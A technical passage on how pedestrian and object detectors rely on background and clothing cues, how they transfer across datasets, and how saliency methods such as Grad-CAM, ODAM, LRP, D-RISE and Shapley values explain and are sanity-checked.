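The detector performed best on backgrounds with middling scores. The share of objects with a usable box fell by 3.6% in the middle fifth and by 9.9% in the fifth that matched best. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that a detector learns detailed patterns in familiar scenes, such as the size, lighting and position of a car at a petrol station, and that a pasted car doesn't fit them. It would have learned fewer such patterns for a scene with no strong association either way.

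This explanation fits the edited images better than the unedited ones, where results were also best in the middle although nobody had pasted anything in. Familiar scenes may contain more crowded or smaller objects, as a bookshelf does. The score also has a weakness, because it relies on a detector that may itself overlook objects where they are rare.

Zlotnikov and colleagues then tried one possible repair, training on edited images. They retrained YOLO26 on 118,000 COCO photographs plus about 11,000 edited ones, using a different kind of edit for each version. On 990 unedited test photographs, training on images with swapped backgrounds raised AP from 0.877 to 0.899, and training on images with blurry noise backgrounds raised it to 0.904, the best result. The number of missed objects fell by 9% to 22%, depending on the edit.

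On test images with swapped backgrounds, relative AP rose only from 0.346 for the ordinary version to 0.385 for the version trained on such swaps, so most of the loss remained. (These values are far below the 0.93 for YOLO26 in the main experiment, so the two tests are evidently not comparable.) The paper also reports that this version gained 11.3 percentage points on types of edit it had not trained on. However, that figure compares its average over four tests with the ordinary version's average over those four plus the background swap, which is by far the hardest. Over the same four tests, the version trained on swaps averages 0.880 and the ordinary version 0.872, a gain of less than one point.

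### Taking the detector to another city

A cross-dataset test trains a detector on one collection of images and tests it on another, with no further training. The images are real, but many things change at once. Hasan and colleagues did this with CityPersons, recorded in and around Germany, and Caltech, about ten hours of video from Los Angeles. The table gives log-average miss rates on the reasonable subset for two detectors designed for pedestrians, CSP and BGCNet, and two general-purpose ones:

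| Detector | Caltech, trained on Caltech | Caltech, trained on CityPersons | CityPersons, trained on CityPersons | CityPersons, trained on Caltech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSP | 5.0% | 12.1% | 11.0% | 43.7% |
| BGCNet | 4.1% | 10.2% | 8.8% | 41.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | 9.7% | 11.8% | 16.4% | 40.8% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 6.2% | 8.8% | 11.2% | 36.5% |

On Caltech, the pedestrian detectors' miss rates more than doubled when they were trained on CityPersons instead, and Cascade R-CNN then did better than both. Hasan and colleagues blame design choices that suit one benchmark too closely, such as preset box shapes. They also tested two versions of an older detector on Caltech. When both were trained on Caltech, the version with pedestrian-specific adjustments had a miss rate of 8.7%, against 12.2% for the plain version. When both were trained on CityPersons, the adjusted version did worse, at 21.1%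 against 17.6%. A poor result in a new city can therefore come from the way engineers set up the detector, even if it doesn't rely on familiar backgrounds.

The training data matters at least as much. All the detectors did badly on CityPersons after training on Caltech, which has only 1,273 different people in 42,782 images. Yet Cascade R-CNN had a slightly lower miss rate on CityPersons after training on EuroCity Persons, a much larger European collection, than after training on CityPersons itself (10.9% against 11.2%). When tested on EuroCity Persons, its miss rate was 6.9% after training on that collection and 17.4% after training on CityPersons, although Hasan, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Pedestrian Detection*, describe the two collections as strikingly alike. Their later study also found that a transformer, a newer type of network, performed worse under large shifts than the convolutional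 networks they had used before.

Recent results show that pedestrian detectors can still transfer poorly between datasets. *Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026) reports tests of YOLOv7 on KITTI and BDD100K, a large and varied set of American driving videos. Training on BDD100K gave an AP of 64.1% on KITTI. Training on KITTI gave only 11.1% on BDD100K, 56.2 percentage points less than training on BDD100K. A large training set alone does not prevent such failures. *Descriptor* (2026), which tested pedestrian detection in infrared images, found that models trained on LLVIP transferred poorly, although LLVIP is far larger than most of the other datasets compared.

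Vehicle detectors show similar losses. *BMD-45* (2026) tested recent designs on footage from fixed traffic cameras, whose view differs from a car's. RF-DETR reached an AP of 0.795 on the BMD-45 dataset after training on it, but only 0.232 after training on the older UA-DETRAC dataset. UA-DETRAC has 1.21 million boxes but only about 8,200 different vehicles, because each vehicle appears in many frames.

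Some of the drop in a detector's score on a new dataset may come from differences in labeling rather than from what the detector sees. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) points out that datasets differ in their lists of classes as well as their scenery, so a cross-dataset test mixes the two effects. *BMD-45* describes one dataset that draws a single box around a bicycle and its rider, and another that usually draws it around the bicycle alone. A detector could find every bicycle and still fail the IoU test, so the researchers left such classes out of the comparison. Testers should relabel a sample of a new city's images by the rules of the training data before attributing the drop to the change in scenery.

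### Changing the clothes

Clothing can cause pedestrian detection to fail even on the same stretch of road. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, tested automatic emergency braking at night with an adult mannequin on a crosswalk. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) describes 167 runs at 40 km/h with three small SUVs from 2023. The mannequin wore white clothes, black clothes, or black clothes with either a reflective jacket or reflective strips on the limbs and joints. Such strips make a person easier for drivers to recognise at night because they show how the limbs move.

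The Subaru Forester hit the mannequin in 2% of its runs, the Honda CR-V in 84% and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average reduction in speed for each condition. With low beams, the figures for the Honda and the Mazda were:

| Car and street lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
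| Honda, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

Neither car slowed for the mannequin wearing reflective strips. Under 20 lux of light, the Mazda cut its speed by 84% for the mannequin in black, but it did not slow when strips were added to the same clothes. Making the mannequin easier for people to see did not guarantee a better response from the car.

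The cause is uncertain. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have seen the bright strips as separate pieces instead of one human form. The test measured braking, so the cause could also be the camera's exposure, the radar that two of the cars carried or the rules for when to brake. The test covered one car of each model, with at most three runs per condition, and did not include the fluorescent clothing that road workers usually wear under their strips. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain why two cars never responded to one kind of clothing at any light level.

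The results also raise doubts about standard test mannequins. The mannequins in the institute's ordinary night test wear black shirts and blue trousers, and the Honda had earned an "advanced" rating in that test. Kidd and Spivey warn that fixed specifications may encourage manufacturers to design for the mannequin. If they do, the test has the same weakness as an i.i.d. test set, and varying the clothes is a simple remedy.

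### Finding out why the score fell

A drop in any of these tests has at least three possible explanations. The detector may have lost a shortcut, it may have lost evidence that it was supposed to use, or the edited image may have looked unnatural to it. Each calls for a different response, and each has a control that can help to confirm it or rule it out:

| Possible cause | Control | Result that supports it |
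|---|---|---|
| A lost shortcut | Remove the suspected cue while the body stays equally visible, then show the cue with nobody there | More misses without the cue, or false detections from the cue alone |
| Lost permitted evidence | Compare people with the same size, visible area and contrast in different surroundings | Equal losses in all surroundings |
| An unnatural edit | Make the same kind of edit without changing the cue | Similar losses from the harmless edit |

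ContextShift includes a rough version of the control for unnatural edits. Besides swapping backgrounds, Zlotnikov and colleagues moved objects within their original photographs and filled the holes with generated background. This also involves cutting and pasting, but it increased misses by only about 16% on average, compared with 90% to 227% for new backgrounds. Five levels of blending, from crude pasting to heavy smoothing, changed the size of the effect but not its pattern, which also appeared in the unedited photographs. Pasting alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the result.

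It is less clear how much of the effect comes from the mismatch between object and place. The researchers also ranked backgrounds by a meaningless score, how similarly the names of the object and place are spelled. As expected, performance showed no pattern along this ranking, but misses still rose by between 40% and 126%. Some of the loss apparently comes with almost any change of background. A developer who wants to attribute the loss to a particular cue, such as crossings, should therefore compare removing it with making an equally large change elsewhere in the scene, such as repainting a similar area of road that has no stripes.

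The lower-half network in the study by Henriksson and colleagues shows why occlusion tests also need a harmless edit. Pasting the same cardboard box beside each pedestrian, without covering any of the body, would show how much the box alone lowers recall. If recall falls only when the box covers the legs, the legs were probably contributing to detection. The detector would then have lost evidence it is permitted to use, and training on more half-hidden people might be the remedy.

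Testing one cue at a time can also miss a shortcut that matters only when the body is incomplete. Suppose, as an invented example, that a tester films the same people with and without a low wall in front of their legs, on a crossing and on plain road, and measures recall:

| | On a crossing | On plain road |
|---|---|---|
| Legs visible | 96% | 95% |
| Legs hidden | 91% | 60% |

Hiding a pedestrian's legs on a crossing lowers recall by 5 points, and removing the crossing while the legs are visible lowers it by 1. Either result alone would suggest that the detector is robust. Making both changes lowers recall by 36 points, because the detector relies on the crossing when the legs are hidden. Filming real people avoids unnatural edits, and using the same people at the same distance keeps the visible part of the body the same across tests. The tester should also film the crossing with nobody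 on it. If the detector reports a pedestrian there, the stripes alone are triggering detections, which violates a list that forbids crossings as evidence.

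## Explaining one correct detection

Tests on hidden bodies and changed surroundings measure a detector's behaviour over many images. They don't show which cue produced a particular box, such as one around a woman stepping off a kerb beside a parked van. Several families of methods are meant to explain a single detection like this, mostly with a saliency map. Their maps of the same detection can be quite different, because a region can be "important" to a score in more than one sense.

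### The box, the score and the crop

A detector usually returns several boxes, so the reviewer first has to choose one, b₀. The reviewer also needs a number that shows how much of that detection is left after a change to the image. Confidence alone is not enough, because hiding a pedestrian's legs may leave a confident box around only her upper half. Florez-Zela (2026), in *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, explained detections in two collections of video from moving cars, PIE and JAAD, using a target score that combines confidence with position:

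f(x) = max [IoU(b, b₀) × s]

Here x is the image, b is any box the detector returns with the same class as b₀, and s is the confidence of b. If there is no such box, f(x) is 0.

Suppose that, with the woman's legs hidden, the detector returns a "person" box with an IoU of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.7. It also returns a "person" box around a man nearby, with an IoU of 0.2 and a confidence of 0.9, and a "bicycle" box. The products for the two people are 0.56 and 0.18, and the bicycle doesn't count, so f(x) is 0.56. A perfectly placed box with a confidence of 0.56 would give the same score, so it helps to record the IoU and the confidence separately.

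The detector's confidence threshold also affects the score. At a threshold of 0.5, a box whose confidence falls from 0.51 to 0.49 disappears, and f(x) drops to 0. Florez-Zela lowered the threshold to 0.001 to keep weak boxes, but the reviewer then has to remember that the deployed detector would discard many of them.

The last choice is how much of the image to examine. A pedestrian fills so little of a driving frame that most random changes would affect only background far from the pedestrian. Florez-Zela cropped each image to three times the width and height of the box, so the box filled about a ninth of the crop. For a pedestrian 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, the crop is 120 by 300 pixels. The explanation then can't include anything outside the crop, such as a crossing sign on the other side of the road.

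Cropping also changes the detector's input, so the reviewer should compute f(x) on the crop before hiding any part of it. If the score is low, there is little to explain. The score was 0.2 or less for 76 of Florez-Zela's 300 JAAD pedestrians, partly because the sample deliberately included weak detections.

Methods that use the network's internals usually explain a raw output, such as the class score of one candidate box before the detector removes duplicates, rather than f(x). *PhaseWin* (2026) notes that a detector's output combines class, location, confidence and post-processing. An explanation of the class score alone leaves out why the detector kept this box and removed its neighbours.

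### Maps made from the network's features

A layer of a detector contains a stack of feature maps, each showing how strongly one feature responds at each point of a coarse grid over the image. Several methods combine these maps into one picture, and they differ mainly in how they weight each map.

*Eigen-CAM* (Muhammad and Yeasin, 2020) proposed a method that needs no weights from the output. EigenCAM arranges the features in a table O, with a row for each location and a column for each feature map. It factorises the table as O = UΣVᵀ and displays O × v₁, where v₁ is the first column of V. The result shows the strongest pattern the feature maps share. The method needs only one run of the detector, but it uses neither the class nor the box, so every detection in an image gets the same map. *You Only Explain Once* (Kelly, Chockler and colleagues, 2023) applied EigenCAM to a photograph of a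 shelf of wine bottles, and it marked almost the whole picture as important.

Muhammad and Yeasin also added adversarial noise to photographs, making tiny changes to the pixels that caused the classifier to give different answers. The EigenCAM maps stayed almost the same. Muhammad and Yeasin present this as a strength because the maps still located the object, but it is a serious weakness for a reviewer who wants to know why the model gave its answer.

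Grad-CAM does take account of the output. It weights each feature map by the average gradient of the class score over all locations, where the gradient is the rate at which the score changes when a feature changes slightly. The saliency map is the weighted sum of the feature maps. Each feature map has the same weight across the whole image, so a map that responds to one pedestrian's head also highlights other pedestrians' heads. *ODAM* (Zhao and Chan, 2023) measured this effect on CrowdHuman, a set of crowd photographs. Of the saliency inside people's boxes, 91.4% was in the boxes of people other than the one whose detection Grad-CAM was supposed to explain.

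Ablation-CAM replaces each feature map with zeros or with its average and uses the change in the score as that map's weight, according to *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025). This measures the effect of removing a feature rather than changing it slightly, but it requires a separate calculation for every map. Each map still gets only one weight for the whole image, so the method probably has the same difficulty with groups.

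ODAM, the method proposed by Zhao and Chan, gives each feature a different weight at each location:

H = ReLU[Σ Φ(∂Y/∂Aₖ) ∘ Aₖ]

Aₖ is a feature map, Y is the output to explain, and ∂Y/∂Aₖ is the gradient of Y with respect to Aₖ at each location. Φ smooths the gradient, ∘ multiplies the values location by location, and ReLU replaces negative totals with zero. On CrowdHuman, the share of saliency in other people's boxes fell to 56.9%. Computing a map takes about 2 milliseconds, compared with about three minutes for D-RISE, a method that repeatedly hides parts of the image.

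Y can be the class score or the position of any edge of the box. In Zhao and Chan's examples, the class score depended mostly on the centre of the object, while the positions of the box edges depended mostly on the object's outer parts.

Gradients can miss duplicated evidence. If the upper body or the legs alone would be enough for a confident detection, a small change to either hardly affects the score, so the map may show little on either. ReLU also removes from the map any region that lowered the score, such as a shop window that made the pedestrian look less like a person.

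A tidy map is not necessarily a better one, either. Zhao and Chan trained detectors to give separate objects more distinct maps, but those maps did slightly worse in deletion tests, which remove the highlighted pixels and measure the drop in confidence. They suggest a trade-off, because a map that perfectly isolates one object leaves out any context the detector used. Separately, 40 people ranked maps from four methods by how reasonable they looked and put ODAM's first in 53.8% of trials, though a reasonable-looking map may still be unfaithful.

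Maps can also come from the cross-attention weights in a transformer detector. The detector assigns each possible object a query, and these weights determine how much information the query draws from each part of the image. *EIVE* (2026) builds a map from one object's weights across the network's layers, without extra runs of the detector. It also proposes training the detector to concentrate its attention. This may make the maps neater, but the reviewer would then be explaining a different detector from the one that made the original detection.

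### Tracing a score back to the pixels

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score and divides it among the neurons that contributed to it, one layer at a time, until it reaches the pixels. To explain one detection, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, start with the class score of its box and set all other outputs to zero. If neuron j has relevance Rⱼ, neuron i in the layer before receives

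Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

where zᵢⱼ is what i contributed to j and zⱼ is the sum of all such contributions. Suppose j has a relevance of 0.8 and received contributions of 3 and 1 from two neurons. They get 0.6 and 0.2. Each neuron then adds up what it receives from all the neurons it fed and passes that total further back.

The fraction becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, leaving zⱼ close to zero, so researchers use modified rules. In Dreyer and colleagues' tests on the detector YOLOv6, the rule LRP-ε did best when they switched off internal features in order of relevance, while LRP-γ did best when they started with none and switched features on. Either rule takes seconds to apply but needs access to every layer.

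Dreyer and colleagues warn that these maps often look much like the predicted box and so add little to it. They also calculate a useful summary for individual features, the context score, which is the share of positive relevance outside the box. In one case, the relevance scores suggested that features that respond to dogs contributed to the detection of a frisbee. When the researchers removed the dog from the picture and filled the gap with background, YOLOv6 no longer found the frisbee, which confirmed that the detection depended on the dog.

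### Hiding random parts of the image

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, explained classifiers without access to their internals by hiding random parts of an image and recording the score each time. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, extended this to detectors as D-RISE. The program draws a coarse grid and keeps each cell with probability p, usually 0.5. It enlarges the grid to the size of the image, blurs the borders between cells and shifts the result by a random amount. It then runs the detector on the masked image and computes the target score. After N masks, the saliency map is

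S = [1 / (N × p)] × Σ f(x ⊙ Mᵢ) × Mᵢ

where Mᵢ is a mask with values from 0 (hidden) to 1 (visible), and ⊙ multiplies each pixel by the mask's value there. Each pixel stays visible in about N × p masks, so its value in S is roughly the average score when it is visible.

An invented example with only four cells shows how this works. The crop contains the woman's upper body (A), her legs (B), the kerb (C) and the parked van (D). Six masks each keep two of the cells, and the reviewer runs two detectors on them:

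| Cells kept | Score, sound detector | Score, detector that relies on the kerb |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| A and C | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| A and D | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| B and C | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| B and D | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| C and D | 0.0 | 0.6 |

Each cell is visible in three masks, so N × p is 3. For the sound detector, the upper body's value is (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.70. The full results are:

| Cell | Sound detector | Detector that relies on the kerb |
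|---|---|---|
| A, upper body | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| B, legs | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| C, kerb | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| D, van | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The highest value moves from the upper body in the first detector to the kerb in the second. The van has a value of 0.30 for both detectors, although neither uses it, because the masks that keep the van also keep other cells. A reviewer should therefore compare the cells with each other and not treat every value above zero as evidence that the detector uses that cell. The individual scores are also worth keeping. With only the kerb and the van visible, the second detector still scores 0.6, so it can report a person with no body in view. This breaks a rule that a kerb may support a detection but not produce one alone.

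Petsiuk and colleagues planted a shortcut to see whether D-RISE would find it. They put a coloured dot at the top left corner of every fire hydrant's box in the training images and trained YOLOv3 on them. In one test image, they placed the dot away from the hydrant, and the detector reported a second hydrant on the background. D-RISE highlighted the dot. A single bright dot is easier to find than a pavement, but D-RISE also showed that detectors used the tap above a sink to detect the sink, although the tap was outside the labelled box.

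The method needs only input images and the detector's outputs, so it works even when the supplier keeps the network secret, but it is slow. With 5,000 masks, it took about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3 and 170 for Faster R-CNN. Florez-Zela used five random sets of 2,000 masks on an 8 by 8 grid, because the maps vary from one set to another. For 600 pedestrians, that requires six million runs of the detector.

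Cell size also affects the map. Large cells may cover the feet and the kerb together, while small ones leave more random speckles unless the number of masks increases. Black patches are also unlike anything in the detector's normal road images.

D-RISE did badly in crowds. In Zhao and Chan's test on CrowdHuman, the highest point of its map fell inside the right person's box only 1.5% of the time, compared with 95.5% for ODAM. The original method multiplies the IoU by the similarity between two lists of class probabilities and, if the detector provides one, by a score for whether the box contains any object. CrowdHuman has only one class, so comparing class probabilities is almost useless. Florez-Zela's f(x) uses the confidence itself and should be less affected, although overlapping boxes can still cause confusion.

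### Dividing the score among body parts

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Here the members are parts of the image and the winnings are the score. The value of part i is the average amount by which the score rises when i becomes visible, over every order in which the parts could appear:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (k − |S| − 1)! / k!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

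S runs over every set of parts without i, |S| is the number of parts in S, and k is the total number of parts. In the four-cell example, the upper body adds 0.6 to the sound detector's score, the legs add 0.3 and the other cells add nothing. If this holds for every combination of cells, these amounts are the Shapley values. The van gets 0, whereas D-RISE gave it 0.30. For the other detector, the values are 0.2 for the upper body, 0.1 for the legs, 0.6 for the kerb and 0 for the van.

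In *Model-agnostic Body Part Relevance Assessment for Pedestrian Detection*, Günder, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to a RetinaNet detector and the 100 largest pedestrians in EuroCity Persons. They used another model, BodyPix, to divide the bodies into parts, but it failed on two of the pedestrians. They then hid different combinations of parts and multiplied the detector's confidence by the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area where two boxes overlap divided by the sum of their areas. Their score resembles f(x) but is more lenient about position, since an IoU of 0.6 corresponds to a Dice coefficient of 0.75.

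With 14 body parts there are 16,384 combinations, so the researchers had to sample. They compared KernelSHAP, a standard way to estimate Shapley values, with their own method, which can also make a part partly visible. Their method keeps about 67% of the body visible on average, because the detection often disappears when more is hidden, which reveals little about individual parts. It fits a straight-line relationship between the visibility of the parts and the score. The results no longer follow the Shapley definition exactly, but 64 samples per pedestrian gave much the same values as thousands. KernelSHAP needed more samples.

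The torso and the face mattered most. Covering the torso with random noise gave it a markedly higher value than filling it in from the surrounding image, so the size of the effect depends on how the hidden area is filled. The torso is also large, so hiding it changes more of the picture than hiding a hand. The study provides little evidence about distant pedestrians, because BodyPix works poorly on small figures. BodyPix also can't separate people in a group.

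The main limitation for finding shortcuts is that the background stays visible throughout. Shapley values add up to the difference between the score with all parts visible and the score with all of them hidden. If the detector that relies on the kerb scores 0.9 on the full crop and 0.6 with the body hidden, the body parts share only the remaining 0.3. A chart of their relative importance would look sensible but leave out the 0.6. A reviewer should therefore also report the score with the whole body hidden, or include the kerb as one of the parts.

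### Finding a part of the image that is enough

Another approach looks for a small set of pixels that produces the same answer when everything else is hidden. *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kroening and Sun, 2021), later presented as *Explanations for Occluded Images*, requires the set to be minimal, with no unnecessary pixels. Suppose a detection counts when f(x) is at least 0.5, and the pattern in the four-cell example also holds for single cells. Then the upper body alone is enough for the sound detector, and the kerb alone is enough for the other detector.

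Finding such a set exactly is impractical for a real image, so Chockler and colleagues first rank regions by responsibility, defined as 1 / (k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other regions that must be hidden before hiding this one changes the answer. If either the upper body or the legs alone would be enough for the detection, hiding one changes the answer only after the other is hidden, so k is 1 and each has a responsibility of 1/2. Responsibility therefore accounts for duplicated evidence that gradients can miss.

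The program divides the image into four regions, calculates the responsibility of each and repeats the process inside every region with some responsibility. It averages the results from 50 random starting divisions, then adds pixels in descending order of responsibility until the model gives its original answer again. Chockler and colleagues tested it with classifiers on photographs in which they had covered part of the object, and more than 60% of the explanations did not overlap the obstacle.

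Kelly and colleagues adapted the method to detectors. They examined all the boxes in an image together, which reduced the average number of runs for ten YOLO detections from 2,071 to 271. One explanation for "person" was a single foot. The foot was enough for the detection, but the detector may also have used the rest of the body in the original picture. An image can have several sufficient sets, and *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023) proves that even deciding whether another one exists is computationally hard.

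Kelly and colleagues also restrict each explanation to the inside of the predicted box, assuming that the box contains all the information needed. This excludes the kerb from the search. A reviewer looking for shortcuts should search the whole crop and test forbidden cues directly, because a search that stops once it finds the upper body won't reveal that a crossing would also have been enough.

A saliency map can speed up the search. Calderón-Peña, Chockler and Kelly (2024), in *Real-Time Incremental Explanations for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, keep the pixels above a threshold in a D-RISE map and find a suitable threshold by binary search. They also reuse the map in later video frames by moving and resizing it with the box, which cut the computing time from 40–277 seconds to 1–39 seconds. Reusing the map assumes that the object is rigid and does not rotate, which suits a van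 better than a person walking. The reused maps closely resembled freshly computed ones, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.96, but the sufficient sets overlapped less, with an IoU of 0.33 to 0.71, so small differences between maps can lead to rather different explanations.

### Why clothing is harder to judge than a crossing

A reviewer can often judge a cue outside the box by its position. High scores on a crossing two metres from the pedestrian's feet are hard to attribute to her body. Position is less helpful for clothing, which covers the same pixels as the body. High scores on the torso could mean that the detector uses the outline of the shoulders or that it responds to a white shirt. *PIEDet* (2026) makes the general point that saliency maps show where a model attends but usually not which concept it finds there. Models built around named concepts are intended to show the concept as well.

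Hiding the torso removes the shirt and the shoulders together, so it can't show which one the detector relied on. The reviewer has to change the clothes and keep the shape, as IIHS did when it added reflective strips to a mannequin's black outfit. An easier method is to recolour the coat in the image and compute f(x) again. If the score falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the colour mattered, even if both saliency maps highlight the torso. *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* (2020) adapts RISE to score colours separately, though for classifiers rather than detectors.

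The box also only roughly separates the object from its surroundings. A box around someone walking includes the road between her legs and often the kerb at her feet. On COCO, 73.1% of the saliency in ODAM's maps lay inside the object's box, but only 57.1% lay inside its exact outline. Some of that difference may arise because the maps are coarse, but a reviewer who measures only the share inside the box would count all of it as evidence from the object.

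### Choosing a method

ODAM and LRP are fast enough to use on many detections, while the slower masking methods suit detections that need a closer look. The detector's design also limits the choice of method. *Explaining What Machines See* (Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad, 2025) points out that some methods work only on detectors that predict boxes in one step, and others only on detectors that first propose regions and then classify them.

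| Method | What it shows | Access and computing | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| EigenCAM | Where the strongest shared pattern of features lies | Internal features; one run | Gives the same map for every box and class |
| Grad-CAM | Where features that affect the class score occur | Features and gradients; one run forwards and one back | Highlights other objects of the same class |
| Ablation-CAM | Where features occur whose removal changes the score | Internal features; one calculation per feature map | Probably highlights other objects of the same class too |
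| ODAM | Where small changes would affect one class score or box edge | Features and gradients; about 2 milliseconds | Can miss duplicated evidence and omits regions that lower the score |
| LRP | How one score divides among the pixels | Every layer; seconds | Varies with the rule and often resembles the box |
| D-RISE | The average score when a region is visible | Images and outputs; thousands of runs | Varies with the masks and gives unused regions values above zero |
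| Shapley values for body parts | How much each part adds to the score on average | Images, outputs and an outline of each part; 64 runs or more | Varies with the filling and can leave out the background |
| Sufficient pixel set | A part of the image that is enough alone | Images and outputs; often hundreds of runs | Finds one set among several, which may not be what the detector used |

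## Checking that an explanation is faithful

A saliency map that fits a pedestrian's outline may still misrepresent how the detector found her. A reviewer can test the map by regenerating it with new random seeds, comparing it with a map from a network with random weights, deleting the highest-scoring regions, and masking specific body parts. The first two tests can only show that a map is useless. Deletion and masking check the map against how the detector's output changes when parts of the image are hidden.

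### Why a plausible map is not yet evidence

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared the saliency maps of an image classifier with the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. The filter uses neither the classifier nor any training data, yet its output looked strikingly like some of the maps. A pedestrian's outline is full of edges, so a saliency method that only traced edges would still seem to show that the pedestrian detector had used her body.

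A map's appearance also doesn't reliably predict how well it will do in a test. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) applied seven explanation methods to a breast scan classifier. Most of the methods that explain a particular class highlighted the lesion in malignant cases, but their results differed substantially when the researchers removed the highlighted areas.

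An implausible map can still be faithful. Some studies grade maps by the "pointing game", the share of maps whose highest point lies inside the labelled object. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2024), in *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels*, note that this measures only location, because a detector may use something outside the box. If a detector relies on a crossing, a faithful map highlights the crossing and counts as a miss in the pointing game.

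### Repeating the explanation with new seeds

D-RISE maps vary from one set of random masks to another. *GeoXplain* (2026) measured this variation for RISE, the method D-RISE extends, on weather models. The correlation between maps from separate sets of masks rose from about 0.06 with 32 masks to 0.68 with 1,024.

Using more masks doesn't always solve the problem. In *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021) ran RISE three times on each of 1,000 photographs, with 32,768 masks per run. The three maps agreed closely enough for only 389 photographs, though the researchers chose the threshold for agreement, and a different one would give a different count. For one photograph of a goldfish, the maps agreed once the masks kept 10% of the cells visible instead of 50%.

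A reviewer can average the scores within each named region, such as the legs or the kerb, and check whether the regions rank in the same order each time. This is more useful than checking for agreement at every pixel, which a reviewer rarely needs.

Maps can also agree without showing anything. If the detector returns the same score c for every mask, the D-RISE formula reduces to

S = (c / p) × (average of the masks)

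where p is the probability that a cell stays visible. The map then shows only which cells the masks happened to leave visible most often. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) treats a correlation above 0.8 between the map and the average mask as a sign of this. A program that reused one set of masks would produce the same empty map every time, so each repeat needs new masks. EigenCAM and Grad-CAM use no random masks, and repeating them on the same detector reveals nothing.

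Retraining the network with a new seed tests something different, because it changes the model as well as the map. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) trained each of several network designs ten times to predict how authentic people find an image. Within each design, the maps from LIME, another method that hides parts of the image, had an average correlation of about 0.85. But *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) trained vision transformers on the same data with three seeds and, in one set-up, found three different kinds of explanation pattern. Explanations can differ in this way without being wrong, since the retrained model may use different evidence. Developers who retrain a detector before release should therefore explain its detections again, even if its AP hasn't changed.

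### Randomising the weights

Replacing a network's weights with random numbers erases what it has learned, so it should also change any faithful explanation of the network. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues used this as a sanity check, randomising a trained classifier layer by layer from the output and comparing each new saliency map with the original. Maps from Grad-CAM and from plain gradients changed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, gave almost the same map however many layers were random, so it could not have been explaining what the classifier had learned.

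Integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one, still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had been randomised. But the signs of the values no longer matched the original, so areas that had counted for the class could now count against it. A reviewer who looked only at the outline would have missed this change.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits.

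*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) repeated the weight test on three detectors, using guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and a smoothed version of each. The result depended more on the detector than on the method. On a checklist of visual changes, where a higher score means more sensitivity to the weights, EfficientDet-D0 scored 7 with all four methods and SSD scored 5. Faster R-CNN scored 5 with integrated gradients but only 1 with guided backpropagation, because a checkerboard pattern stayed in its maps after randomisation. The checklist involves judgement and the study used only 15 images, but the differences show that a method that passes on one detector needs to be tested again on others.

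The result of a randomisation test also depends on which weights the tester randomises. Beemelmanns, Zahr and Eckstein (2023), in *Explainable Multi-Camera 3D Object Detection with Transformer-Based Saliency Maps*, tested a driving detector that combines six cameras. The saliency maps were meaningless when they randomised all the weights. When they kept the trained layers that extract image features and randomised only the rest, the maps were noisy but still highlighted some relevant objects.

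Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that even a clear pass proves little. Testers often compare two maps, A and B, with the structural similarity index, which includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_AB is the covariance of the maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If a method produces only noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the factor. The two maps then count as very different, so the useless method passes.

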